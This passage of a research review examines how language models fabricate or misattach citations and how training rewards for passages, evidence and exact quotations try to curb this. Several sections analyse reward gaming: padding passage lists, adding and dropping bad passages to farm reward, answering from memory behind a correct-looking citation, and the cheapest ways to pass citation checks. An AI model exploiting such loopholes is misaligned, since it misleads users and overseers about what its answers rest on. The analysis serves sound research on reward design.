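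Participants also could not have noticed that the chatbot wrote each answer before the search engine looked for pages to go with it. Even the relevant citations were therefore added to answers that had not drawn on them.

A larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), found that people rated answers with valid references no better than answers with invalid ones. The 4,927 participants, a representative sample of US adults, read answers from Google's AI search feature to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Li and Aral randomly assigned some participants to see references, and varied whether those references were valid or were broken, invalid or made up. Participants rated the answers for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales.

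References increased people's trust in an answer and their willingness to share it, and it made no difference whether the references were valid. The increase was larger among people without a college degree, and it reached statistical significance for only three of the nine questions. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, but evidently not enough for them to penalize the fakes. Li and Aral tested the effect of nonexistent references, but did not put invented facts into the answers themselves.

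Readers can also overlook failures of support. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers from models with web search, and sorted the citations by whether they supported the claim beside them, were irrelevant to it or contradicted it. In a statistical model of the choices, supporting citations were associated with a higher chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are associations in users' ordinary choices, so other qualities of heavily cited answers could explain some of the pattern.

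Experts with the sources at hand do better. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, found that they clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 of its comparisons, made by 102 researchers. After allowing for length and content, they found that one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, although the researchers slightly preferred a wider range of sources.

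In the smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with doctoral training also penalized mismatches between the in-text citations and the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. The four model judges showed no comparable penalty on the same pairs. Expertise and access to the sources therefore seem to help, though a reader can spot this kind of mismatch without opening any source.

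### Inventions in court filings

Lawyers are trained to check what they cite and have a professional duty to do so. Software companies have sold them tools that search legal databases before answering, some with promises of "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports a pre-registered evaluation of such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 alone. These percentages include false statements about real cases as well as invented cases, and they apply only to the products tested at that time. The evaluation did not measure how often lawyers noticed the errors.

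Court records show some of the bad citations that filers missed or did not look for. In August 2025, a federal judge in Arizona sanctioned a lawyer over a brief in a Social Security appeal. Cronkite News (2025) reports that the brief cited three cases that did not exist, each with a case number and the initials of a real judge of that court. A check that confirmed only the judges would have passed all three. The judge found that 12 of the 19 cases in the brief were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", a count that includes both nonexistent cases and real cases that did not support the brief's claims. If the lawyer had read two of the 19 at random, she or he would have had about an 88% chance of finding at least one bad citation.

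Such cases have multiplied. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Many filings come from people representing themselves, who are not expert readers, so the figures for lawyers are more relevant. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Its figures come from a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin.

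The database includes false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases and law that courts have since overturned, as well as invented cases, according to Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated authorities for *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, and one fabricated and four misrepresented authorities for a British immigration case from November 2025. When such cases are added together, it is hard to tell from the total which kind of failure is growing.

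These totals cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on a language model or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Some of the growth must come from wider use of language models and from opponents and judges who now know to look for invented citations. Lawyers also made citation errors before they had language models. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified over 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, and the automated checker it tested also found several errors in older briefs to state supreme courts.

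*Commit or Abstain?* cites research showing that the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. It also mentions that documented cases of hallucinated citations now include judges' own orders.

### Inventions in accepted papers

Peer review provides a different test, because reviewers read papers to find fault with them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines fabricated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and had people verify what the software flagged. It found 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of the papers scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

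*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a similar proportion in research on language technology. It compared the references in 17,842 papers from three conference series in 2024 and 2025 with a database of known papers, then checked the unmatched references by hand. About 300 papers, or 1.7%, contained at least one reference that nobody could identify. Over 4,000 of the 17,842 were workshop papers, which may have had lighter review.

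In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One reference gave the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. A reviewer would have recognized the names, which probably made the reference more convincing.

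All these conference studies count fabricated references, but none measures how often a real reference fails to support the sentence that cites it, so the share of papers with some faulty citation may be much higher. The studies also cover only accepted papers. They leave out any submissions that reviewers rejected for fabricated references, so they can't show what fraction reviewers catch.

The low number of fabrications per paper makes them easy to miss. The affected NeurIPS papers had about two each. Suppose a paper has 50 references, two of them invented, and a reviewer looks up five at random. The chance of finding at least one of the two is

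1 − (45/50 × 44/49) ≈ 19%

If four reviewers each did this independently, they would still miss both inventions about 43% of the time. Only about one paper in a hundred is affected, so the four would look up some 2,000 references for every affected paper they reviewed.

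## Does it help to reward a model for finding the right passage?

Peer reviewers miss invented references partly because looking up each one takes time. But a program can check every passage a model names, so a developer who has recorded the right passages can reward the model for finding them. *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) supports this kind of reward with a mathematical argument and a training experiment.

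### Why right answers teach little about where to look

Suppose a user asks why a company's profit fell, and the full explanation is spread across five passages in different parts of its annual report. If the model finds four of them but gives the wrong answer, it scores 0 under an outcome reward, the same as if it had found none. Training therefore doesn't favor the better search.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a formula. They treat the model as first selecting some passages and then writing an answer. They assume that the average answer reward is a fixed baseline, which covers lucky and partly informed answers, plus an amount that depends only on which of the needed passages the model selected. Selecting one more needed passage can raise this amount but never lower it. The learning signal for a passage is the rate at which the average reward rises as the model becomes more inclined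 to select that passage. Their result is

signal ≤ p(1 − p) × g × A

where p is the probability that the model selects the passage, g is the most that the passage can add to the average reward, and A is the probability that the model has already selected the other passages that make this one useful.

In the profit example, suppose the model picks each of the five passages independently with probability 0.1, and only the full set earns the reward of 1. Then p(1 − p) is 0.09, g is 1, and A, the chance of picking the other four, is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. The signal is therefore at most 0.000009. Only one output in 100,000 would contain the full set and earn the reward, so the model would learn almost nothing from it. Arunkumar and colleagues' models also learned almost nothing from their outcome reward, but because nearly every output earned it. If the model in the profit example picked each passage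 with probability 0.5 instead, A would be 0.0625 and the signal about 1,700 times as strong, so the problem is worst at the start of training.

The proof works only if the model picks each passage independently, although Chen and colleagues also state the result for models that pick related passages together. Suppose the model selects all five passages with probability 0.1 and otherwise selects none of them. The true signal for each passage is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, while the formula allows at most 0.009. A model that follows a cross-reference from one passage to the next behaves somewhat like this, so an outcome reward can teach it more than the formula suggests.

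However, training did stall as predicted. With an outcome reward alone, the share of needed passages that the model listed soon levelled off, and so did its accuracy on the training questions.

The remedy is to reward the model for each needed passage it finds, whether or not it finds the rest. In the profit example, a reward of 0.1 per needed passage would add 0.1 × p(1 − p), or 0.009, to the signal, assuming the model picks passages independently. That is a thousand times the signal from the answer reward, and it doesn't depend on A.

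### Scoring a list of passages

In Chen and colleagues' method, a program splits the document into numbered passages. The model lists the numbers of the passages it selects as relevant, then writes its answer. The program compares the model's list with the recorded list.

The simplest score would be recall, the share of needed passages that the model lists. A model can get perfect recall by listing every passage in the document, so the score must also take account of precision, the share of listed passages that are needed. Chen and colleagues use the F-beta score, which combines the two:

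F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives more weight to recall. They set β to 2, and the formula then simplifies to

F = 5 × correct passages / (4 × needed passages + listed passages)

If a question needs four passages and the model lists five, three of them correct, F is 15/21, or 0.71. If the model instead lists all 50 passages in the document, F is 20/66, or 0.30. Recall alone would be 0.75 for the first list and 1 for the second.

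A model can still raise its score by padding its list. If three of the five passages it lists are correct and one correct passage is missing, adding any passage with more than a one in seven chance of being the missing one will raise its average score. This is deliberate, because missing one essential passage can ruin an answer, but a long list is weak evidence that the model can identify the passages its answer came from.

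Chen and colleagues pay only a tenth of F unconditionally (they call this share η and set it to 0.1). The model earns the other nine tenths only if its answer is also correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the totals for a question that needs four passages are as follows:

| Passages listed | F | Total reward if the answer is right | Total reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
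| The four needed passages | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Five passages, three of them needed | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0.07 |
| All 50 passages | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.03 |
| No needed passage | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A model that lists exactly the right passages but gives a wrong answer earns very little, so it can't do well by finding passages and ignoring the question. But a model that answers correctly without listing any of the needed passages still earns half the maximum, so it can still be rewarded for answering from memory.

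### The LongRLVR experiment

The method needs questions with a record of which passages support each answer, and few existing datasets provide this for long documents. Chen and colleagues therefore had a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, write such questions. They split books, scientific papers and code of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens into 64 passages per document, and grouped passages on similar themes. For each of four groups per document, the model wrote three questions with answers and listed the passages each answer needed. The same model then graded the results from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues kept each document's best question if its grade was high enough, which left about 46,000 questions.

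Before training each model, they removed the questions it already answered well with the full document. This probably also removed many that it could have answered from memory.

They trained three models on this material in three ways: by imitating the recorded answers (supervised fine-tuning), with an outcome reward alone, and with the passage reward added. They then tested the results on three benchmarks. RULER-QA has questions that require combining facts from a long text, LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about realistic documents, and LongReason has artificial multiple-choice reasoning problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

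| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | None | 62.77 | 30.4 | 49.31 |
| | Outcome reward | 67.80 | 32.4 | 49.62 |
| | Outcome and passage reward | 80.33 | 36.2 | 53.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | None | 65.00 | 33.0 | 66.45 |
| | Outcome reward | 66.90 | 32.4 | 69.27 |
| | Outcome and passage reward | 78.67 | 38.6 | 79.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | None | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.55 |
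| | Outcome reward | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
| | Outcome and passage reward | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

(The paper gives the 14B model's starting point on LongBench v2 as 39.8 in one place and 40.2 in another. The lower figure is for the outcome reward, and the higher one is for the model before this training.)

The passage reward gave the best result of the three methods in every comparison. For the 14B model, training with an outcome reward alone slightly lowered all three scores, and imitation lowered them more. On RULER-QA texts of 128,000 tokens, twice the length of the longest training documents, the 14B model scored 83.5% with the passage reward, compared with 64.2% after training on outcomes alone.

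When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the list, the 7B model became good at finding passages, and its LongBench v2 score rose quickly but later declined. With the combined reward, the score kept improving. Setting η to 0.1 worked better than 0, which made the reward too rare early in training, and better than 1, which rewarded the list regardless of the answer. The best value of β was 2. Splitting the test documents into anything from 16 to 128 passages made little difference.

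The choice of training questions also affected the score. The 7B model scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 after training on the best-graded questions, 36.6 with middling ones and 34.8 with the worst. Removing the hard questions instead of the easy ones lowered its score to 35.8. The gain over the outcome reward was 6.2 points, so a developer with poorer questions could lose over half of it.

### Rewarding changes to the evidence

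If the program scores the model's list of passages only once, the model gets no credit for noticing that a passage is misleading and discarding it. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) scores such changes directly. Before answering the question, its model can add passages to a collection of evidence, drop them, or link two by explaining how they jointly support the answer.

The score for each change comes from a verifier, a second, smaller language model that stays fixed during training. Gao and Marttinen give the verifier the question and the collected evidence, but not the full document, and calculate the probability it assigns to each part of the correct answer. The value of the evidence is the proportion by which it reduces the average negative log-probability of these parts, which is lower when the verifier assigns them higher probabilities. Evidence that doesn't help has a value of 0,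 and evidence that makes the answer certain has a value close to 1.

Suppose the annual report gives revenue for 2024 in one passage and for 2025 in another, and the question asks for the growth rate. Either passage alone has a value of 0, and together they have a value of 0.8. The model adds the 2024 passage first. This earns nothing at once, because one figure doesn't reveal the growth rate. To correct for this, Gao and Marttinen also check how much value the final collection would lose without the passage, which is 0.8. The immediate gain, limited to between −0.3 and 0.3, counts for 60% of the reward, and the later check counts for 40%:

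first passage: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

second passage: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50

If the model also adds a passage about cost of sales and the value falls to 0.6, dropping that passage earns 0.2. The penalty for adding it was only 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, so on these raw scores a model could raise its total by adding bad passages just to drop them. Gao and Marttinen allow at most seven additions and three removals per output, partly to prevent such loops, and removals count for less than additions in the final reward.

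The reward for linking two passages is the amount by which they are more valuable together than separately, which is 0.8 here. It depends only on which two passages the model links, so an explanation that contains an invented figure gets the same reward as an accurate one.

These rewards work only if questions need several passages. Gao and Marttinen therefore discarded any question for which one passage alone had more than 80% of the value of the full set. For example, this filter would remove the growth question if the chairman's letter gave revenue growth as 10.9%. The researchers trained on 9,000 questions, 3,000 from Chen and colleagues' collection and the rest from three public datasets. They also mixed in passages that a language model had written to be plausible but unhelpful.

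They compared their method with an outcome reward and with a passage-list reward similar to Chen and colleagues', which gave equal weight to precision and recall. On LongBench v2, the results were as follows:

| Model | Outcome reward | With passage-list reward | With evidence-state rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 48.8 |

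On 150 separate test questions with known evidence, the 14B model's final collection contained over 85% of the needed passages. The model also kept fewer misleading passages than the one trained with the list reward. When Gao and Marttinen removed the reward for dropping passages, the model kept the most misleading ones.

The middle column is also a partial check on Chen and colleagues' result. The list reward improved on the outcome reward by only 0.7 to 2.2 points across all three benchmarks, whereas Chen and colleagues found gains of 3.8 to 6.7 points on LongBench v2 and 12 to 16 on RULER-QA. The experiments differed in several ways, including the number of questions, the weight on recall and the selection of RULER tasks. The smaller gains therefore don't contradict the larger ones, but they suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the setup.

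### Where the benefit comes from

Adding a second reward can change how much the answer reward counts, which might itself affect the results. *CoEM* (2026), which describes a method for models that read long material in pieces and keep a memory of it, controls for this by holding the weight of the answer reward constant. Averaged over three training runs, feedback on evidence raised scores by 4.5 and 5.6 points on two sets of questions that each require several documents.

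In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation with search agents, models that send queries to a search program, read the results and search again. They built 14,000 training questions from recorded relations between Wikipedia entries, so they knew which passages established each step. One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. An agent has to find that the monarch was Naratheinkha, his father was Narathu, and Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. If its searches return evidence for the monarch and the dynasty but not for the family link, it has covered two of the three steps.

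Huang and colleagues rewarded each search for the new steps it covered, which raised the average answer score on seven benchmarks from 51.25 to 54.34. The score measures word overlap with the reference answer. They also used these benchmarks while developing the method, so the result may be inflated.

They then shuffled the rewards among searches at the same stage of different attempts at a question, so a search could receive credit for what another had found. The average fell to 52.22, so about a third of the gain remained even when the credit went to the wrong searches.

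Huang and colleagues ran another test that bears on Chen and colleagues' argument. If step rewards help mainly by providing a training signal when every attempt fails, they should matter most for questions on which all attempts earn the same answer score. When Huang and colleagues applied the search reward only to those questions, the gain over the outcome reward fell from 3.09 points to 0.82. When they applied it only to the other questions, the gain was 2.77. Both restrictions also reduced the total amount of reward, and the relative gains might differ for questions on which nearly every attempt fails. In this experiment, though, most of the benefit came from questions on which the answer reward already gave some guidance.

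An earlier experiment found no consistent benefit. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave search agents a bonus of 0.1 when their final answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the correct answer as a string of text. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points in three of four comparisons and rose by 0.3 points in the other. The check was crude, because an answer such as "1974" can appear in an irrelevant passage. And because correct final answers never received the bonus, it could not distinguish those based on good evidence from lucky guesses.

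Crude matching can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues used a similar check for the answer text, rewarded the search that found it, and gained about 2.3 points. How the reward is used in training seems to matter as much as what it measures.

Outcome rewards can also do better than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. *LoongRL* (Wang et al., 2026) reports gains of 23.5 and 21.1 percentage points for 7B and 14B models on questions that require several facts from a long text. According to Gao and Marttinen, this method rewards only the final answer. It mainly changes the training questions, so that the model has to follow a chain of keys through the text to find the real question before it can answer it (*LoongRL*, earlier version, 2025). The benchmarks and comparisons differ from Chen and colleagues', so the gains don't show which method is better. But a developer without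 labelled evidence may be able to get some of the same benefit by writing questions that a model can't answer without reading the text.

### Labels, alternatives and use

The passage reward is only as reliable as the labels that mark which passages matter. In Chen and colleagues' data, one language model wrote the questions, chose the evidence and graded its own choices, so it could easily approve its own mistakes. Its grades were still somewhat informative, since models trained on the best-graded questions did better than those trained on the worst-graded ones. Huang and colleagues' reward also helped, and their labels came mainly from recorded relations and their source passages, so the benefit doesn't depend on having a language model choose the evidence.

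A more persistent problem is that a document often contains more than one good source for a claim. One of Chen and colleagues' training questions is why the Mehrikans, a people in J. A. Mitchell's novel *The Last American*, died out despite winning a naval war against Europe. The recorded evidence is passages 3, 29, 59 and 61. In the excerpts Chen and colleagues print, passage 29 describes the climate and diseases that destroyed the population, passage 59 describes the greed that caused the war, and passage 61 describes the victory. Passage 3 mostly mentions the climate again, and their explanation of the example relies on the other three. A model that lists only passages 29, 59 and 61 has enough to answer the question, but its F is 15/19, or 0.79.

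The loss can be much larger when only one passage is on record. If the record lists page 61 for revenue and a model finds the same figure in the chairman's letter, its F is 0, so it gets the same total reward as a model that cites an irrelevant page.

*SEEDS* (2026) trains search agents to choose which documents to open. It reduces this problem by marking some documents as neutral and penalizing missed evidence only when the final answer is wrong. Gao and Marttinen's method doesn't depend on a recorded list, because it rewards any passage that makes the correct answer more predictable, but it does require the correct answer and a reliable verifier.

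A passage number is also an imprecise reference. When Chen and colleagues split a document of 64,000 tokens into 64 passages, each contains about 1,000 tokens. A model that cites the right passage but reads the cost row of a table instead of the revenue row still gets the full reward for its list of passages. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) criticizes passage numbers as too coarse and instead rewards the use of short word sequences from the key evidence. *RecaLLM* (2026) has the model repeat passages from the source and reduces the reward if it does so too often. However, for questions about long documents without labelled evidence, the model gets the full passage reward, before penalties, for repeating any passage, even an irrelevant one. Comparing words makes the reference more precise, but it is hard to decide what counts as an exact quotation.

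Even a perfect list of passages doesn't show that the model used them. Chen and colleagues' formula treats the answer reward as depending on the listed passages, but the model can see the whole document and can answer from a passage it didn't list. The recalled answer to the growth question, with its correct reference to page 61, would earn the full 2.00. Writing the list before the answer doesn't prevent this, because the model may have settled on the answer before it wrote either. Gao and Marttinen warn that their model's record of additions and removals may not faithfully explain its answer.

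Some evidence suggests that finding passages and answering well from them are separate skills. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the list, the model kept finding the right passages while its benchmark score fell. Huang and colleagues compared agents trained with and without their search reward on 1,200 further questions. The reward raised the average share of evidence found from 27.5% to 32.0%, and the number of questions with complete evidence from 142 to 167. Among questions with the same share of evidence found, the agents trained with the reward did not consistently give better answers, so they had learned mainly to find more evidence.

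## What can a program check in a quotation or a citation?

A quotation identifies a few words that a program can search for in the source almost instantly, whereas a passage number can refer to a thousand tokens of text. Programs can also check citations in cruder ways. The table compares four checks, from weakest to strongest, as they would apply to an answer about the annual report.

| Check | Rule | What it excludes | Cheapest way to pass without reading |
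|---|---|---|---|
| A citation is present | Look for a page number or quotation marks | Answers with no citation | Write "(page 61)" after every sentence |
| The reference exists | Look it up in a database, or confirm that the annual report has that page | References to works or pages that don't exist | Cite a famous paper, or any low page number |
| The quoted words occur in the source | Search the source for the exact words | Invented or altered quotations | Quote a stock phrase such as "the financial statements", or copy any sentence |
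| The quotation contains the claimed figure | Search the quotation for "457" | Quotations that never mention the figure | Copy any line with a number in it and report that number |

Checking only that citations are present can reward fabrication. Naboulsi's simple scoring model, which mostly counted references, favoured the models that fabricate more. But the other checks can test only the citations a model gives, so a model that cites nothing can't fail them. A developer therefore also needs to penalize missing citations, and it is easy to set that penalty too low.

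### Rewarding references that exist

In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Goyal rewarded a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, for citing references that exist. The model answered medical questions and listed references without any documents to read. A program looked up each reference in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two public indexes of scholarly work, and accepted it if its details matched an entry closely enough. In a test on 47 references, the program accepted no fakes and wrongly rejected about 7.7% of the real ones.

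The reward for an answer was

(valid references − 2 × invalid references) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

and an answer with no references scored −1.

The program rejected 85.5% of the model's references before training and 76.7% after 750 training steps. The model still gave between seven and eight references per answer, and the number of verified references in 160 answers to 40 test questions rose from 168 to 287. A 70B model from the same family did better without any of this training, with 68.5% of its references rejected.

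Training beyond step 750 didn't help. By step 1,479 the rate had risen back to 79.7%, and a smaller 3B model also performed best at step 750. Goyal calls this a training horizon, a point after which further training brings no improvement, and tested several explanations. Updates shrank during the first run, so the model might have stopped learning, but results also got worse in a second run that continued from step 750 with updates of constant size. The model used words such as "may" and "suggests" about as often as before, so it hadn't become less cautious. The scores within each group also stayed different enough to learn from. Goyal thinks the most likely cause is that many small updates moved the model away from its original state and damaged its memory of real references.

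The decline is small enough to be due to chance. Goyal picked step 750 as the best using the same 40 questions that measured the improvement, which biases the measured improvement upward, although results improved on 30 of the 40.

Part of the improvement may come from the model leaving out details. The share of references with a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. The program rejected a reference if its DOI led to a different paper, so leaving out a DOI the model could not reproduce reliably gave the reference a better chance of passing. Readers lose nothing when a model omits a wrong DOI, but a reference without any DOI is harder to check.

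The reward also did not depend on whether a reference was relevant to the question. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study with a matching title, while the trained model cited better-known research on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

The scoring rule can favor citing nothing. If every sentence has a citation and a share v of the references is valid, the reward is v − 2(1 − v), or 3v − 2. This is higher than the −1 for citing nothing only if v is above one third. At its best, the model got about 23% of its references right and averaged −1.31, so it would have scored better with no citations. Goyal had included the −1 to prevent that. Presumably the model did not learn to omit citations because it seldom left out all its references during training, and training can reinforce only what a model produces.

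### Exact quotations in GopherCite

When the model has a source, a program can check the quoted words against it. A program can also prevent inexact quotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that answers a question from web pages found through Google Search and supports the answer with one quotation. Once the model starts to quote, the software lets it choose only words that continue an exact passage from the page.

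People still had to judge whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for reinforcement learning and to choose among up to 64 candidate answers. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation.

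They also measured how much the choice of quotation matters. They paired the correct answers to the factual questions with different passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the answers.

| Text attached to the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |
| The first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
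| A passage that a person had selected | 83.5% |

A program that searches for exact words would accept all four. A model that learned only to copy genuine sentences would pass this check, but its quotations would rarely support its answers, even if every answer was right.

Forcing a model to quote exactly doesn't teach it to choose quotations well either. When the researchers applied the same restriction on quotations to the underlying model, with a few examples in its prompt and no further training, it gave plausible and supported answers to only 20.7% of the explanation questions.

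A supported answer can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. This is partly because GopherCite has to include a quotation, and few web pages state that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings.

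Menick and colleagues add that a model can mislead with genuine quotations by choosing only those that support its answer. They suggest having a second model look for quotations that count against that answer.

### Verified quotations for judges without the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested an arrangement of this kind on QuALITY, the reading task that Wen and colleagues also used. Two copies of a model read a story and argue for opposite answers over three rounds. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments but not the story. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

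For comparison, Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model with the same quotation tool argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. That answer was wrong half the time. The researchers limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
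| Arguments from one model | 54% | 78% |
| A debate between two models | 76% | 88% |

The model judges did little better than guessing when there was only one advocate, even though a program had checked every quotation. A model defending a wrong answer can still find sentences in the story that seem to support it. In a debate, the opposing model has read the same story and can quote what the first model left out.

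Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a separate model predicted the judge would prefer. This widened the gap in judges' accuracy between debates and arguments from a single advocate. It lowered accuracy with a single advocate but raised it in debates, because the side with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness.

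Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 78% when they had a single advocate. The judges could also question the advocate and follow its reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the verified quotations.

The reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment also judged arguments about these stories without seeing the stories, but it had no program to mark which quotations were real. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that such a program would have exposed the invented quotations, but might not have been enough to make the reward favour right answers.

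### A penalty for inexact quotations

*RLSeek*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), puts a check on quoted words directly into a training reward. (They are a different team from the one that trained search agents.) Their model is a detector that reads a source and a text another model wrote from it, and marks the parts of the text that the source doesn't support.

In one example, the source is a restaurant's listing and the text being checked mentions takeout and catering. A detector that reasons without quoting marks both as consistent with the listing. RLSeek's detector quotes the entry for takeout, then quotes the restaurant's attributes, which don't mention catering, and marks "catering services" as unsupported.

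The idea came from an analysis of a detector trained with an outcome reward. The detector's reasoning contained no quotations about 20 percentage points more often when it found none of the unsupported text than when it found some. This is only a correlation, and harder texts might lead to both missing quotations and wrong answers.

The outcome part of RLSeek's reward is the span F1, which combines precision and recall by comparing the characters the detector marked with the ones that people had marked. If neither the detector nor people marked anything, the F1 is set to 1.

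The reward then subtracts a penalty for poor quotation. If any reasoning step lacks a quotation, the penalty is 0.5. Otherwise the program finds each quotation's longest common substring with the source, meaning the longest unbroken run of characters that appears in both, and calculates

penalty = average over all quotations of (1 − length of that run / length of the quotation)

An exact quotation costs nothing, and one with no resemblance to the source costs 1.

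### What the penalty misses

Suppose the annual report contains the 40-character line "Revenue for 2025 in millions of USD: 457". If the detector changes the last digit and quotes 459, the first 39 characters still match, so the penalty is 1/40, or 0.025. If it copies the figure correctly but drops the "s" from "millions", the longest matching run is 27 of 39 characters, and the penalty is 0.31. The penalty for the harmless slip is about twelve times the penalty for the wrong figure, because it depends on where a change falls, not on how the change affects the meaning.

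A quotation that mixes two lines can also pass with a small penalty. If the report has a matching line for 2024 that ends in 412, a quotation that gives 2024 revenue as 457 shares its first 38 characters with that line, and the penalty is 0.05.

Averaging across quotations reduces these penalties further. The detector usually gives four or five quotations per text, and with five, the altered digit lowers the score by 0.005. Inventing one of the five entirely lowers it by at most 0.2, while leaving a step without a quotation lowers it by 0.5. A detector that can't find a suitable passage therefore loses less by making one up than by leaving the step without a quotation, though it would lose even less by copying any genuine sentence.

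Small penalties can still have large effects in training, because the update depends on how an output's score compares with the rest of its group. RLSeek uses groups of 16. Suppose all 16 outputs mark the same text and have one quotation each, and only one output has the altered digit. That error is then the only difference in the scores, and the output's advantage is about −3.9. If the detection scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same error lowers the advantage by less than 0.1.

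A program that requires an exact match would reject both the quotation with 459 and the one with the missing "s". It might also reject a faithful quotation because the source breaks a line in the middle. A developer can remove differences in spacing and punctuation before comparing, and still require every digit to match.

The penalty raised the overlap between the detector's quotations and the source to nearly 100% within 50 training steps. Without it, the overlap fell to about 55% as the detector began to paraphrase. Even with an average near 100%, the quotations can still contain a few wrong digits, since each one barely lowers the average.

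The penalty does not discourage quotations that are genuine but irrelevant. Huang and colleagues had a language model judge relevance, and it rated about 96% of the quotations relevant to the claims they accompanied. That share stayed about the same throughout training, so the penalty probably had little effect on it. The model's judgments matched the majority opinion of three people on 92 of 100 examples.

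They argue that irrelevant quotations don't help a detector find unsupported text, so the outcome reward discourages them. This makes sense for a detector, which can hardly identify from memory what another model added to a particular document. It is less certain for a model that writes answers, because a model that can answer from memory can still earn the outcome reward with an irrelevant quotation.

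### How much RLSeek improved detection

Huang and colleagues tested their detector on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and short articles in which people have marked the unsupported parts. They compared it with detectors trained with two earlier methods. One method used only the outcome reward, and the other, CAPO, also gave less weight to texts with no unsupported parts. The figures are span F1 scores, averaged over the three kinds of text.

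| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 54.4 | 56.6 |
| CAPO | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| RLSeek | 57.5 | 60.1 |

Asking for quotations in the prompt, without training, helped less, raising Qwen3-14B from 33.7 to 38.2 and OpenAI's o3 from 51.2 to 52.1. When the 7B model was trained with the instruction to quote but without the penalty, it scored 54.9, barely above its score with the outcome reward alone.

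RLSeek improves modestly on CAPO. The 14B model's gain came mostly from answers to questions, where it scored 4.0 points higher, compared with 0.8 on summaries and 0.4 on articles written from structured data. It still missed over 40% of the unsupported characters. On a separate private set of news summaries, the 7B model scored 55.0, compared with 53.5 for CAPO.

### Does the quotation contain the figure?

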